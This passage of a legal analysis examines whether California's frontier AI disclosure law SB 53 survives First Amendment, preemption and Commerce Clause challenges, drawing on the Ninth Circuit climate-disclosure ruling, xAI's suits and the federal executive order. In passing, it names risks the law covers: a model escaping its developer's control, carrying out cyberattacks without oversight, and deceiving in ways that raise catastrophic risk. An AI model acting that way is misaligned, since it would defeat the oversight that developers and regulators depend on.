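- **A company's own emissions.** These include emissions from the energy it buys. The court treated the reports as commercial speech, because they state facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. It compared them to product warnings and upheld them under intermediate scrutiny.
- **Emissions by suppliers, customers and others.** The court applied strict scrutiny because these reports mainly concern other people's conduct. A company would often have to rely on industry averages, and the figures had too little to do with investment decisions.
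- **Climate-related financial risks.** The court applied strict scrutiny here too, and SB 261 probably failed in its entirety.

For the first group, WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court credited studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by roughly 7% to 8%. It also noted that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

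SB 261, by contrast, would have required companies to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to assess how climate change should influence their business strategy (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). The court called these "subjective ideological assessments". The three judges all agreed on this point (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). One of them, Mark Bennett, would have blocked the emissions reports as well.

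The ruling is a preliminary decision about who will probably win, and the trial court still has to hear the full case. That court must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the provision on suppliers and customers. WilmerHale expected further review, with any request for the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case due around November 23.

### xAI and the training data law

The closest AI case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, the summary must address twelve topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since 2022. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data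 Law* (2025) reported that xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

xAI's speech claim starts from the fact that the law compels it to speak. It also argues that the law singles out certain content and that legislators acted partly out of concern about biased AI, which is a political subject. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, found both of those arguments weak, since the law never asks companies about bias and its exemptions are for uses such as security and national defence. A third argument could have much wider effects. xAI wants courts to confine *Zauderer* to rules that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj wrote that this would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question, along with familiar disclosure rules on finance, health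 and safety.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training data disclosure law on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The judge did think xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a preliminary injunction requires more than that.

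xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The argument on appeal is largely about the test. Bernal had applied intermediate scrutiny, xAI wants strict scrutiny, and California wants the most lenient test, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted.

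The climate ruling improved California's chances in this appeal. A published Ninth Circuit opinion normally binds the court's later panels, and a summary of training data looks much more like a report of a company's own emissions than a forecast of climate risk. Even before that ruling, Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group supporting California, told Transformer that courts would probably favour the state.

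A California victory would give SB 53 only partial protection. If the court accepts the training data law because it requires facts, developers could still object to the parts of SB 53 that require judgments. A broad victory for xAI would be much more damaging, since strict scrutiny could then threaten even the requirement to list a model's intended uses.

### The trade secret claim

xAI also argues that California is taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had submitted pesticide data to a federal agency. The Court held that disclosure could amount to a taking of data submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not of data submitted after Congress had warned companies that the agency might disclose it. For a similar reason, Sokhansanj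 thought that xAI's claim could be stronger because AB 2013 also applies to models released before its enactment.

xAI must still identify a valuable secret that the law forces it to reveal. The trial judge found that it had not done so, according to Weld (2026), in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If the Attorney General accepts those as sufficient, xAI will struggle to explain why its own summary would have to reveal more.

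The same claim would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents and exempts reports to the state from public records requests. Its duties also apply to documents that companies write after the law took effect. A developer might have a claim if officials released its secrets anyway, but it would challenge the officials' conduct more than the statute.

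### Basic facts and test results

SB 53's basic transparency report is the easiest part of the law to defend. It contains facts about a product that the developer is offering to people, such as a model's release date and intended uses, so the Chamber's objection to emissions reports does not apply. A challenger would have to argue, as xAI does, that the state may compel disclosure of such facts only to correct a deception. The Ninth Circuit has already rejected that limit on *Zauderer*, and the reporting requirement would probably survive intermediate scrutiny too.

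Test results are also largely factual, even when a customer or investor dislikes them. In the earlier example of novices planning a pathogen, a reader can take the two groups' scores as a record of what happened. California could compare such results to emissions figures or crash-test results.

A developer's lawyers would answer that AI testers have no agreed unit for measuring danger, as there is for carbon dioxide, which companies measure in tonnes. Whoever designed the test had to choose which steps to include, who counted as a novice and how to score a partly correct answer. In *X Corp.*, the court refused to treat numbers as neutral when a company had to make a contested judgment to produce them.

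That argument seems too strong for most tests, because almost any safety test, including those for cars and medicines, involves choices of method. SB 53 also lets developers make those choices themselves. The argument applies better to the conclusions that a company draws from its results. "The model poses no catastrophic risk" is a prediction, unlike a test result such as "users completed 50% of the steps". SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments as well as the results.

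### Catastrophic risk as fact or opinion

The framework is the most exposed part of SB 53. A challenger would compare a developer's account of its danger thresholds and safeguards to the reports under SB 261, where companies had to predict uncertain events and explain how those events should affect their plans. The justification that a developer must publish for a material change is also uncomfortably close to the reasons for company policy that the court protected in *X Corp.*

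The challenger could also cite the leaked draft of the December 2025 federal order, which dismissed the fears behind California's law as speculative. Experts do disagree about whether AI could escape human control, and scientific disagreement can matter in court. In *NAWG v. Rob Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller. An international cancer agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but other regulators, including the US Environmental Protection Agency, had not found that it was likely to cause cancer. The court therefore did not consider the warning purely factual and uncontroversial.

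California has a serious argument that SB 53 is different. The Legislature defined catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, and did not ask developers whether AI is good for society or how it should be regulated. A developer that considers the danger negligible can say so. SB 261 required companies to assess how laws, lawsuits and public opinion might affect their finances, whereas SB 53 requires developers to assess whether their own products could help kill people. That assessment is closer to the health and safety warnings that *NIFLA* did not call into question, and to the kinds of risk that *NetChoice* suggested a state might be able to make businesses report.

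Companies in other dangerous industries already make such predictions. Federal rules require many chemical plants to prepare risk management plans that describe a worst-case accident. A court that treated every forecast of physical harm as an ideological opinion would cast doubt on those rules too, and judges usually try to avoid such results.

A chatbot can contribute to a catastrophe by giving someone information, so a lawyer challenging SB 53 could argue that it makes developers assess the danger of speech, as the children's law did. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk weakens this argument by excluding information that people can readily find elsewhere. The definition also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control, which involve the software's actions rather than the information it provides.

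"Catastrophic risk" is therefore partly a factual subject. A model's test results are facts, and the chance that it will contribute to 50 deaths is a scientific estimate that may be badly wrong. Deciding how large a chance is acceptable is a value judgment. SB 53 leaves that judgment to the company but requires it to explain how it decides. A court could reasonably accept the factual parts and block the rest, much as the Ninth Circuit did with the climate laws.

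### Whose message is it?

The classic objection to compelled speech is that the government forces people to deliver its message. In *NIFLA*, clinics had to post a notice the state had written. NetChoice now makes the same objection to a California law that will require mental health warnings on social media, saying the law would make platforms "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*).

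Under SB 53, a developer writes its framework in its own words, chooses its own thresholds and may publicly disagree with the state. It is therefore hard to argue that Anthropic's or Meta's framework conveys California's message, and readers are unlikely to think it does.

SB 53 could still violate the First Amendment even though developers write their own frameworks. Companies would also have written their own documents under the laws that required content moderation reports, assessments of risks to children and climate risk reports. The Ninth Circuit objected to those laws because they forced companies to form and reveal opinions on subjects the state had picked. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, so a developer cannot stay silent about loss of control even if it would prefer to.

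The state has a stronger argument that a framework is also an operating plan, which developers must follow. The state may regulate dangerous conduct even when the regulation requires some writing. For example, a rule requiring a factory to have an evacuation plan mainly regulates how the factory is evacuated. California could argue that publishing the plan merely lets people check it. This argument works well for procedures, such as who approves a release, but less well for explanations of why the developer considers a risk tolerable.

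### Confidential reports to the state

After *NetChoice*, California cannot defend requiring incident reports and internal-use summaries for the Office of Emergency Services by saying only that the public will not see them. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), although that case was about freedom of association. It struck down California's requirement that charities disclose their major donors to the state, even though the state promised to keep the names confidential. California had collected the lists from thousands of charities but hardly used them in investigations.

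Incident reports are still easy to defend. They are short accounts of past events, and regulators could hardly supervise aviation or medicine without something similar. The best argument against them is that a company must sometimes judge whether an event qualifies, for example by deciding whether a model's deception materially increased catastrophic risk. But that judgment affects only a small part of an otherwise factual report.

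The summaries of internal use are a harder case. They contain assessments rather than events, and they may concern a model that the company is not offering to anyone. A court might well conclude that they are not commercial speech, since they may not relate to any sale. But the state asks only for summaries of assessments that developers have already made, and it has an obvious reason to want early warning of a danger that customers cannot observe. After the framework, these summaries are probably the part of the law most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

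### The ban on false statements

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk restricts speech instead of compelling it. The state has a strong case for applying the ban to advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. For example, a developer that sold a model by claiming to have run a safety test it never ran would have a weak First Amendment defense.

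But the ban also reaches statements outside advertising, such as testimony to legislators. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and made clear that a statement does not lose all protection just because it is false. Political speech receives the strongest protection. If the Attorney General sued over a prediction that AI will be safe, the company could argue that he was punishing it for taking one side in a policy debate.

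The climate ruling suggests that SB 53's ban on misleading statements could be challenged. Morrison Foerster recounts that California defended its climate laws partly as a way to prevent misleading speech, citing companies that advertised their environmental virtues while lobbying against climate legislation. The court did not consider that conduct inherently misleading. However, SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects most honest predictions, and a judge could also read the ban narrowly. The ban is therefore likely to survive in general, even if some applications fail.

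### If a court applied strict scrutiny

If a court applied strict scrutiny to the framework, the challenger would probably win, though California would have a better case than it had for climate reports. Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as a state interest can be, but California would find it harder to show that nothing less intrusive would work.

In the climate case, the court suggested that the state could encourage voluntary disclosure, publish its own estimates or regulate emissions directly. Voluntary disclosure in AI has been patchy, as the governor's working group found. Officials might also be able to estimate a factory's emissions from outside, but they cannot estimate an unreleased model's abilities that way. Still, California would want evidence that publishing frameworks reduces danger, and one year of SB 53 has produced nothing comparable to the emissions studies.

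If a state cannot require developers to explain how they manage a risk, it could regulate them directly by setting safety standards and testing the models, as California's November recommendations propose. This might compel less speech, but it would burden developers more and be more likely to change a model's answers. A strict reading of the First Amendment could therefore push states toward the rules on model outputs that federal officials dislike most.

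The Ninth Circuit has been willing to apply strict scrutiny. Eleven days before the climate ruling, it blocked a California law that stopped employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about politics or religion. Tallman (2026) explained for the court in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* that the law depended on the topic of the employer's speech. The ruling offers little direct help to a developer because it did not involve a disclosure law, but it suggests that judges will look closely at laws that single out a subject.

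### Has anyone sued?

xAI has been the most willing of the large developers to go to court, and it has aimed at other laws. Besides AB 2013, it challenged Colorado's discrimination law in April 2026 and then a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images, which Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, described in July.

Developers have plausible reasons not to challenge SB 53 in court, so the absence of a suit does not show that the law is constitutional. Most of them already published safety frameworks, compliance costs them little, and suing for the right to keep quiet about catastrophic risk would attract bad publicity. Until November 2026, they also had no full appellate opinion against mandatory company risk reports to rely on.

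A trade association may be more likely to sue than a developer. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53 as a bill and helped bring the successful case about employers' meetings. A developer could instead wait until the Attorney General sought a penalty, then raise the First Amendment in its defence. It might challenge only the provision he was enforcing, and the court would not need to rule on the rest.

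Challengers could also sue in New York and Illinois after those states' laws take effect in January 2027. Federal judges there do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, so the same wording could survive in one state and fail in another. From 2028, Illinois will also require developers to publish an outside auditor's criticism of their compliance. Illinois could defend the audit report as a factual check on a company's promises, but a developer forced to publish a conclusion it disputes would have a more traditional compelled-speech claim than any it could bring against SB 53.

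## Can existing federal law or executive action override the state laws?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute, regulation or court order relieved a frontier developer of its duty to publish under SB 53. The December 2025 executive order gave tasks to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Most of these agencies missed their deadlines, and none appears to have acted against a frontier disclosure law. Most of the tasks could not displace a state law even if the agencies completed them.

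### How federal law displaces state law

Courts recognise three forms of preemption:

- In express preemption, Congress writes a ban on state regulation into a statute. When it deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, it barred states from regulating fares, routes and services.
- In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. This is why a state cannot set its own radiation safety standards for nuclear power plants.
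- In conflict preemption, a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a state-law claim against Honda for selling a car without an airbag, because a federal regulation had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices.

Every form of preemption requires a federal law. The airbag case was decided on the basis of an agency's regulation, but Congress had authorised the agency to write it. The law firm Baker Botts compared the December 2025 order to the airline statute and to the Clean Air Act, which restricts state rules on emissions from new cars. All three aim for one national standard, but Congress enacted the two statutes, while the order relies on lawsuits and coordination within the executive branch.

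A federal preference for light regulation is not enough to override state laws. After Congress let its controls on oil prices expire, oil companies argued that this had created a national free-market policy, which Puerto Rico violated by regulating gasoline. In *Puerto Rico v. Isla Petroleum* (1988), the Supreme Court disagreed because no statute in force contained such a policy. The administration's position on AI is similar to the oil companies'. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court added that the Constitution gives precedence to federal laws, not to the "priorities or preferences of federal officers".

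The president cannot override state laws alone. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that it did not bind Texas, because no statute or treaty gave him that power. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, the law firm Manatt's advice to AI companies, therefore calls the December 2025 executive order a statement of intent.

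No existing federal statute clearly preempts state frontier safety laws. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is perhaps the closest candidate. It protects online services from liability for what other people post and overrides inconsistent state laws. But SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to publish its own documents, so Section 230 offers little basis for preempting it.

### The foreign affairs exception

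The best precedent for preemption by the executive branch involves a California disclosure law. In 1999 the state required insurers to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families claim unpaid benefits. Meanwhile, the president negotiated agreements with Germany, Austria and France that favoured voluntary settlement of these claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down California's law by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's foreign policy.

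The administration could try to extend this reasoning to AI by arguing that state disclosure laws weaken the country in its competition with China. Manatt expects a related legal challenge to SB 53's computing threshold. Federal lawyers would argue that the threshold singles out large American developers, ignores smaller ones that may be just as risky, and intrudes on federal authority over national security and industrial policy.

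*Garamendi* depended on formal agreements with other governments about the same insurance claims, and *Medellín* later described that line of cases as narrow. No comparable agreement covers what AI developers tell the public. SB 53 also does not single out American developers, since a Chinese company that met the same thresholds would formally have the same duties. The foreign-affairs preemption argument would be stronger if the United States signed an agreement with another country on AI safety reporting, but today it does not excuse developers from any disclosure.

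### The order's deadlines

Andy Jung of TechFreedom reported in a June 2026 article for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The table includes known later developments.

| Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished on June 22, with no sign of it since |
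| Commerce Department's notice on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished on June 22 |
| FTC policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1, apparently not final |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its evaluation | Waiting for Commerce on June 22 |

### The Justice Department's task force

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force in a memorandum to all Department of Justice employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its members include representatives of the office that argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. Baker Botts thought the members' seniority showed that the department would treat challenges to state AI laws as matters of constitutional importance.

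The department has since intervened in one lawsuit over a state AI law and filed its views in another. xAI brought both.

The first was the challenge to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the department joined in April 2026, filing its own complaint. The complaint alleged that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorising discrimination based on race, sex, religion and other characteristics, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. WLF's article counts this as the task force's first victory. But the state had already agreed to the pause, and legislators soon replaced the law, so the case is little guide to whether the department's argument would have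 succeeded after a full hearing.

The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software. On August 18 the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party to the case. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the department argued that the law reached further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law. The filing is in tension with the White House's assurance, reported by ABC News, that it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children.

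The judge refused to block the Minnesota law on September 4. He did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He found that xAI had not shown the required immediate, irreparable harm, partly because it sued almost three months after the law's enactment and only days before it took effect. "If xAI genuinely feared irreparable harm," he wrote, it would have acted sooner, as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI's lawyers filed notice that they would appeal to the Eighth Circuit, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). A federal appeals court has since paused the law, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's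 AI "nudification" ban*.

The judge's point about delay could matter in California. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so a developer seeking an emergency order now would have to explain why it complied for eleven months first. A challenger to the New York or Illinois law would not have that problem yet, because most of the duties under those laws have not begun.

Neither of xAI's cases involves a frontier disclosure law, and the department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. It could not easily reuse its Colorado argument, because a duty to publish safety tests does not classify anyone by race or sex.

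The Justice Department may lack authority to bring a First Amendment suit without a developer as plaintiff. A federal civil rights statute lets the Attorney General join private equal protection cases of general public importance, but no similar statute covers compelled speech. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the Attorney General could not sue Philadelphia over alleged police violations of residents' constitutional rights, because Congress had not authorised such a suit. California would probably cite that ruling if the department sued alone to protect developers' speech. WLF's article notes that the department relied on xAI to bring the Colorado case and warns that the department would face greater difficulties on its own. The government has firmer authority to sue over interstate commerce or preemption, but its arguments against disclosure laws are weaker on those grounds.

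Baker Botts expected each challenge to begin with a referral from the Commerce Department, followed by a lawsuit and a court order. The executive order does not require a referral, and the Justice Department joined the Colorado case without a published list. But a challenge still requires a lawsuit and a court order.

On November 5, 2026, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, using the administration's new name for AI. The new group will absorb the AI Litigation Task Force, according to an October memo from Attorney General Todd Blanche. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*, reported that it will lead prosecutions of people, companies, criminal gangs and foreign states that misuse AI. One of its leaders said the department would push companies to keep tight controls on their AI, which is also an aim of frontier safety laws. The department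 has not disclosed the new group's budget or staffing, so it is unclear whether suits against states will get more attention or less.

The task force cannot itself suspend a developer's duty to publish. It can ask a judge to do so, but the states can enforce their laws until a judge agrees. Manatt warned companies that pausing work on California's requirements in the hope of preemption would be a bet on litigation that could take years.

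### The Commerce Department's evaluation

The evaluation was due on March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Commerce does not appear to have published it by early December, so there is no official list of "onerous" state laws, and nobody outside the government knows whether a list would name SB 53.

Commerce has not explained the delay, but the administration may have changed its strategy. In March the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and WLF's article interprets this as a shift away from executive action. Publishing a list could also be awkward after a year of serious AI incidents, since the administration would have to either call safety disclosure onerous or omit the best-known frontier laws.

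Even if Commerce named SB 53, the law would remain in force. The order relies on the statute defining the duties of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration. That office advises the president and coordinates federal policy, but it has no power to invalidate a state statute.

Publication would still start the FCC's deadline and identify which states might lose broadband money. It might also discourage legislators elsewhere from copying the listed laws, although the threat of being listed has had little effect so far. ABC News reported in June that legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more state AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's law, described her state as "pretty independent."

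The evaluation could not stop a developer's duty to publish, even if Commerce released it tomorrow with SB 53 at the top.

### The FCC and communications law

If Commerce had met its deadline, the FCC would have had to open its proceeding by early June. Since Commerce apparently never published the list, the FCC's 90 days have not started. The order does not forbid starting early, but in June the FCC was still waiting.

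After opening a proceeding, the commission would still have to propose a disclosure standard, consider public comments, vote on a final version, and defend it in court.

The FCC's larger problem is its limited authority. The Communications Act of 1934 gives it power over communication by wire and radio, which it uses mainly to regulate telephone companies, broadcasters, cable operators and users of the radio spectrum. The FCC does not regulate banking just because banks reach their customers over communications networks, and the same reasoning applies to AI developers.

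The FCC could point out that the act defines an "information service" broadly enough to include a service that generates information for users over a telecommunications network. A chatbot arguably fits this definition. But Congress gave the FCC much less power over information services than over telephone service, so classifying chatbots this way would not give the commission the authority it needs.

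The FCC encountered the same problem with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. After it classified broadband as an information service and repealed its own net neutrality rules, it tried to stop states from adopting theirs. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down this blanket ban, reasoning that the commission cannot preempt state law in an area it has no authority to regulate. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit let California enforce its own net neutrality law for similar reasons. Both cases were about internet providers, which are much closer to the FCC's usual business than AI developers are.

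In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), an appeals court struck down an FCC rule that required makers of digital televisions to include technology that recognised a copy-protection signal. The court reasoned that the commission's power over transmissions did not extend to what a device did after receiving one. By the same logic, the FCC would struggle to regulate a model that a company is training or testing inside its own data centre. Much of what SB 53 requires developers to disclose concerns that stage.

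The commission could also use Section 253 of the act, which lets it displace state laws that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service or have that effect. It might argue that state AI laws slow the modernisation of networks, which increasingly depend on AI. That argument could be plausible against a law that stopped a telephone company from using AI to route calls, but requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework on its website seems unlikely to prevent anyone from offering telephone service.

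Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which would have helped the FCC. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so a court would now decide for itself whether a 1934 law on wire and radio communication covers frontier models.

Even if the FCC overcame all these objections, its standard would presumably require some disclosure, so a developer might still have to publish a document, though a different one. A company could also challenge the federal standard under the First Amendment, using the same compelled-speech arguments it could make against SB 53.

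The FCC cannot currently override a developer's state-law duty to publish, because it has no disclosure rule and probably lacks the power to make one for AI models.

### The FTC's policy statement

Unlike the FCC, the FTC clearly has authority over AI companies, because the ban on deceptive practices applies to most businesses. But the order calls for a policy statement, which creates no new legal duties, and a court can reject the agency's reasoning.

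Courts have not let agencies preempt state law through statements of this kind. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient who had lost an arm after an injection sued the drug's manufacturer under Vermont law for inadequate warnings. The Food and Drug Administration had written, in the introduction to a regulation, that such lawsuits interfered with its work. The Supreme Court gave this view no weight and let the verdict against the company stand. The introduction was not a rule, and the agency had not let states or other interested parties comment on its position. The FTC did invite comments on its AI proposal, so courts may take its position more seriously, but inviting comments would not turn a policy statement into a rule.

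The FTC can write binding rules about deception, but the process is slow and requires evidence that the practice is widespread. Even a binding rule might not directly override a state law. In 1989 the commission issued a rule to override state restrictions on how optometrists could run their businesses. A federal appeals court struck down the rule the next year, in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC*, because Congress had not clearly given the FTC power over states acting as lawmakers. The FTC Act also does not expressly preempt state consumer protection law, and almost every state has its own ban on deceptive practices.

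The FTC would therefore have to rely on conflict preemption, by showing that a developer could not obey both a state law and the federal ban on deception. It is easiest to imagine the FTC trying this against a law that leads a developer to secretly change its model's answers, which is the FTC's complaint about Colorado's law.

A state disclosure law could conflict with federal law if it required a statement the FTC considered false. For example, if California made every developer announce that its model was likely to cause mass deaths, a company with good evidence to the contrary might have to deceive its customers to comply. SB 53 requires no such statement, and it prohibits misleading statements, as the FTC does.

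Redactions could mislead customers. If a developer published three reassuring test results but removed a fourth because it revealed a security weakness, a business customer relying on the report might get too favourable an impression of the model. But SB 53 allows redactions without requiring them, and developers must describe what they remove. The developer could satisfy both the state and federal governments by saying in general terms that one test had revealed a weakness.

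SB 53 could also give the FTC more deception cases. The agency has long accused companies of deception for breaking their published privacy policies, and it could make the same kind of case against a developer that ignored its published safety framework. Federal and state law would then both require the developer to keep its published promises.

The FTC's proposed statement cannot stop a developer's duty to publish, and a final version could not either.

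### Broadband money

The order's funding condition can pressure states without preempting their laws. As of June 22, Commerce had not issued the notice that would impose the condition, and ABC News reported earlier that month that the White House had given no sign of withholding money. Without a list, Commerce also has no official basis for deciding which states the condition covers.

If Commerce did impose the condition, states could challenge it on at least four grounds.

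Congress sets the terms of the broadband money, and the 2021 law that created the program does not make a state's eligibility depend on its AI laws. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that President Trump could not withhold grants from local governments that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised that condition. California would rely heavily on that ruling. It could also cite the proposed ban on state AI regulation that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. That ban was tied to broadband money, so Congress had considered a similar condition and declined to adopt it.

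Timing could also be a problem, because states planned their broadband projects for years under rules that did not mention AI. The Supreme Court has said that grant conditions must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting.

The condition must also relate to the purpose of the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress reduce highway funds for states with a drinking age below 21, since young people driving home from bars in neighbouring states made the roads more dangerous. To establish a comparable link, the order requires Commerce's notice to describe how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks, according to the Federal Register. The link is weak for SB 53, because a household in rural California can get the same internet connection whether or not Anthropic publishes a safety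 framework.

Manatt emphasises coercion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten to take away states' existing Medicaid funding if they refused to expand the program, and called the threat a "gun to the head". Manatt thinks the precedent favours states in the AI dispute. For California at least, this is probably the weakest of the four arguments. The Medicaid threat put more than 10% of a typical state's budget at risk, while the highway condition in *Dole* affected less than 0.5% of South Dakota's. California's potential broadband allocation was $1.8 billion, spread over several years, and its annual budget is about $320 billion:

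$1.8 billion ÷ $320 billion = 0.0056, or about 0.6%

The condition covers only part of the allocation, so the true share is even smaller. A poorer state that depended more on the money would have a stronger coercion argument.

Under the order, a state may agree not to enforce a law in exchange for keeping other discretionary grants. Of the order's provisions, this comes closest to suspending a disclosure duty without a court ruling. If California's officials signed and honoured such an agreement, a developer that stopped publishing would face no state penalty for the time being. The statute would still require publication, and whistleblowers could still sue over retaliation. There is no public sign that California, New York or Illinois has signed such an agreement.

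The funding condition can only give a state a reason to repeal its law or stop enforcing it, so it cannot itself end a developer's duty to publish. The states with frontier laws have shown little interest in repealing them or stopping enforcement.

### Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this power a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even when Congress has passed no law. It is therefore the administration's best chance of defeating a state law without Congress, apart from the First Amendment. Developers can also raise it.

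The clause mainly prevents protectionism, such as a state taxing or excluding out-of-state competitors to favour its own businesses. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes in the state, which would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000. The Court thought the state's interest in having the fruit labelled as grown in Arizona was too slight to justify the expense.

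Critics of state AI laws also argue that because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, one state's rule on how to develop models in effect applies nationwide.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small enclosures. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. These farmers said the law would raise their production costs by about 9%, and that supply chains were too complicated to keep pork bound for California separate.

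All nine justices rejected a nearly automatic ban on state laws that have the practical effect of controlling business in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that many ordinary state laws have such effects. The farmers did not claim that California had favoured its own producers, which would have been their strongest argument.

The justices voted five to four to uphold the dismissal of the farmers' case, but the majority disagreed about balancing burdens against benefits. Some thought judges had no sensible way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty, while others thought the farmers had not shown a large enough burden on interstate commerce. The other four justices would have let the case continue. The *Pike* balancing test therefore still applies, and a challenger with strong evidence of a heavy burden could win.

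The states have a strong reply to the claim that their laws discriminate against out-of-state developers. SB 53 imposes the same duties on developers wherever they are based. Many of the largest, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have their headquarters in California, so much of the burden falls on the state's own companies. These companies can also lobby the Legislature far more easily than Iowa's pig farmers could.

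The burden also looks smaller than the one in *Ross*. The highest available estimate is about 0.7% of revenue, for a developer that is just large enough to face the full duties and prepares its documents separately for three states. That figure leaves out the Illinois audit and any extra safety tests, and it is not directly comparable to the 9% rise in production costs in *Ross*. Still, a challenger would need much better evidence than anyone has produced. Manatt describes *Pike* as a test that depends on detailed facts and often favours states, particularly when a law plausibly protects public safety.

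A challenger would have a stronger case if the state rules conflicted. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to use curved mudguards, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. A driver could not legally cross both states without changing mudguards. The frontier AI laws do not conflict in this way, since one framework can satisfy all of them. If one state required developers to publish a test result that another forbade them to reveal, *Bibb* would be directly relevant.

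SB 53 has one weakness that the pork law lacked. The pork law applied only to pork sold in California, so a farmer could avoid it by selling elsewhere. SB 53's definitions do not require a developer to offer its model in California or have an office there. Read literally, the law would require a large company to publish a framework even if it trained and sold its frontier model only in Texas.

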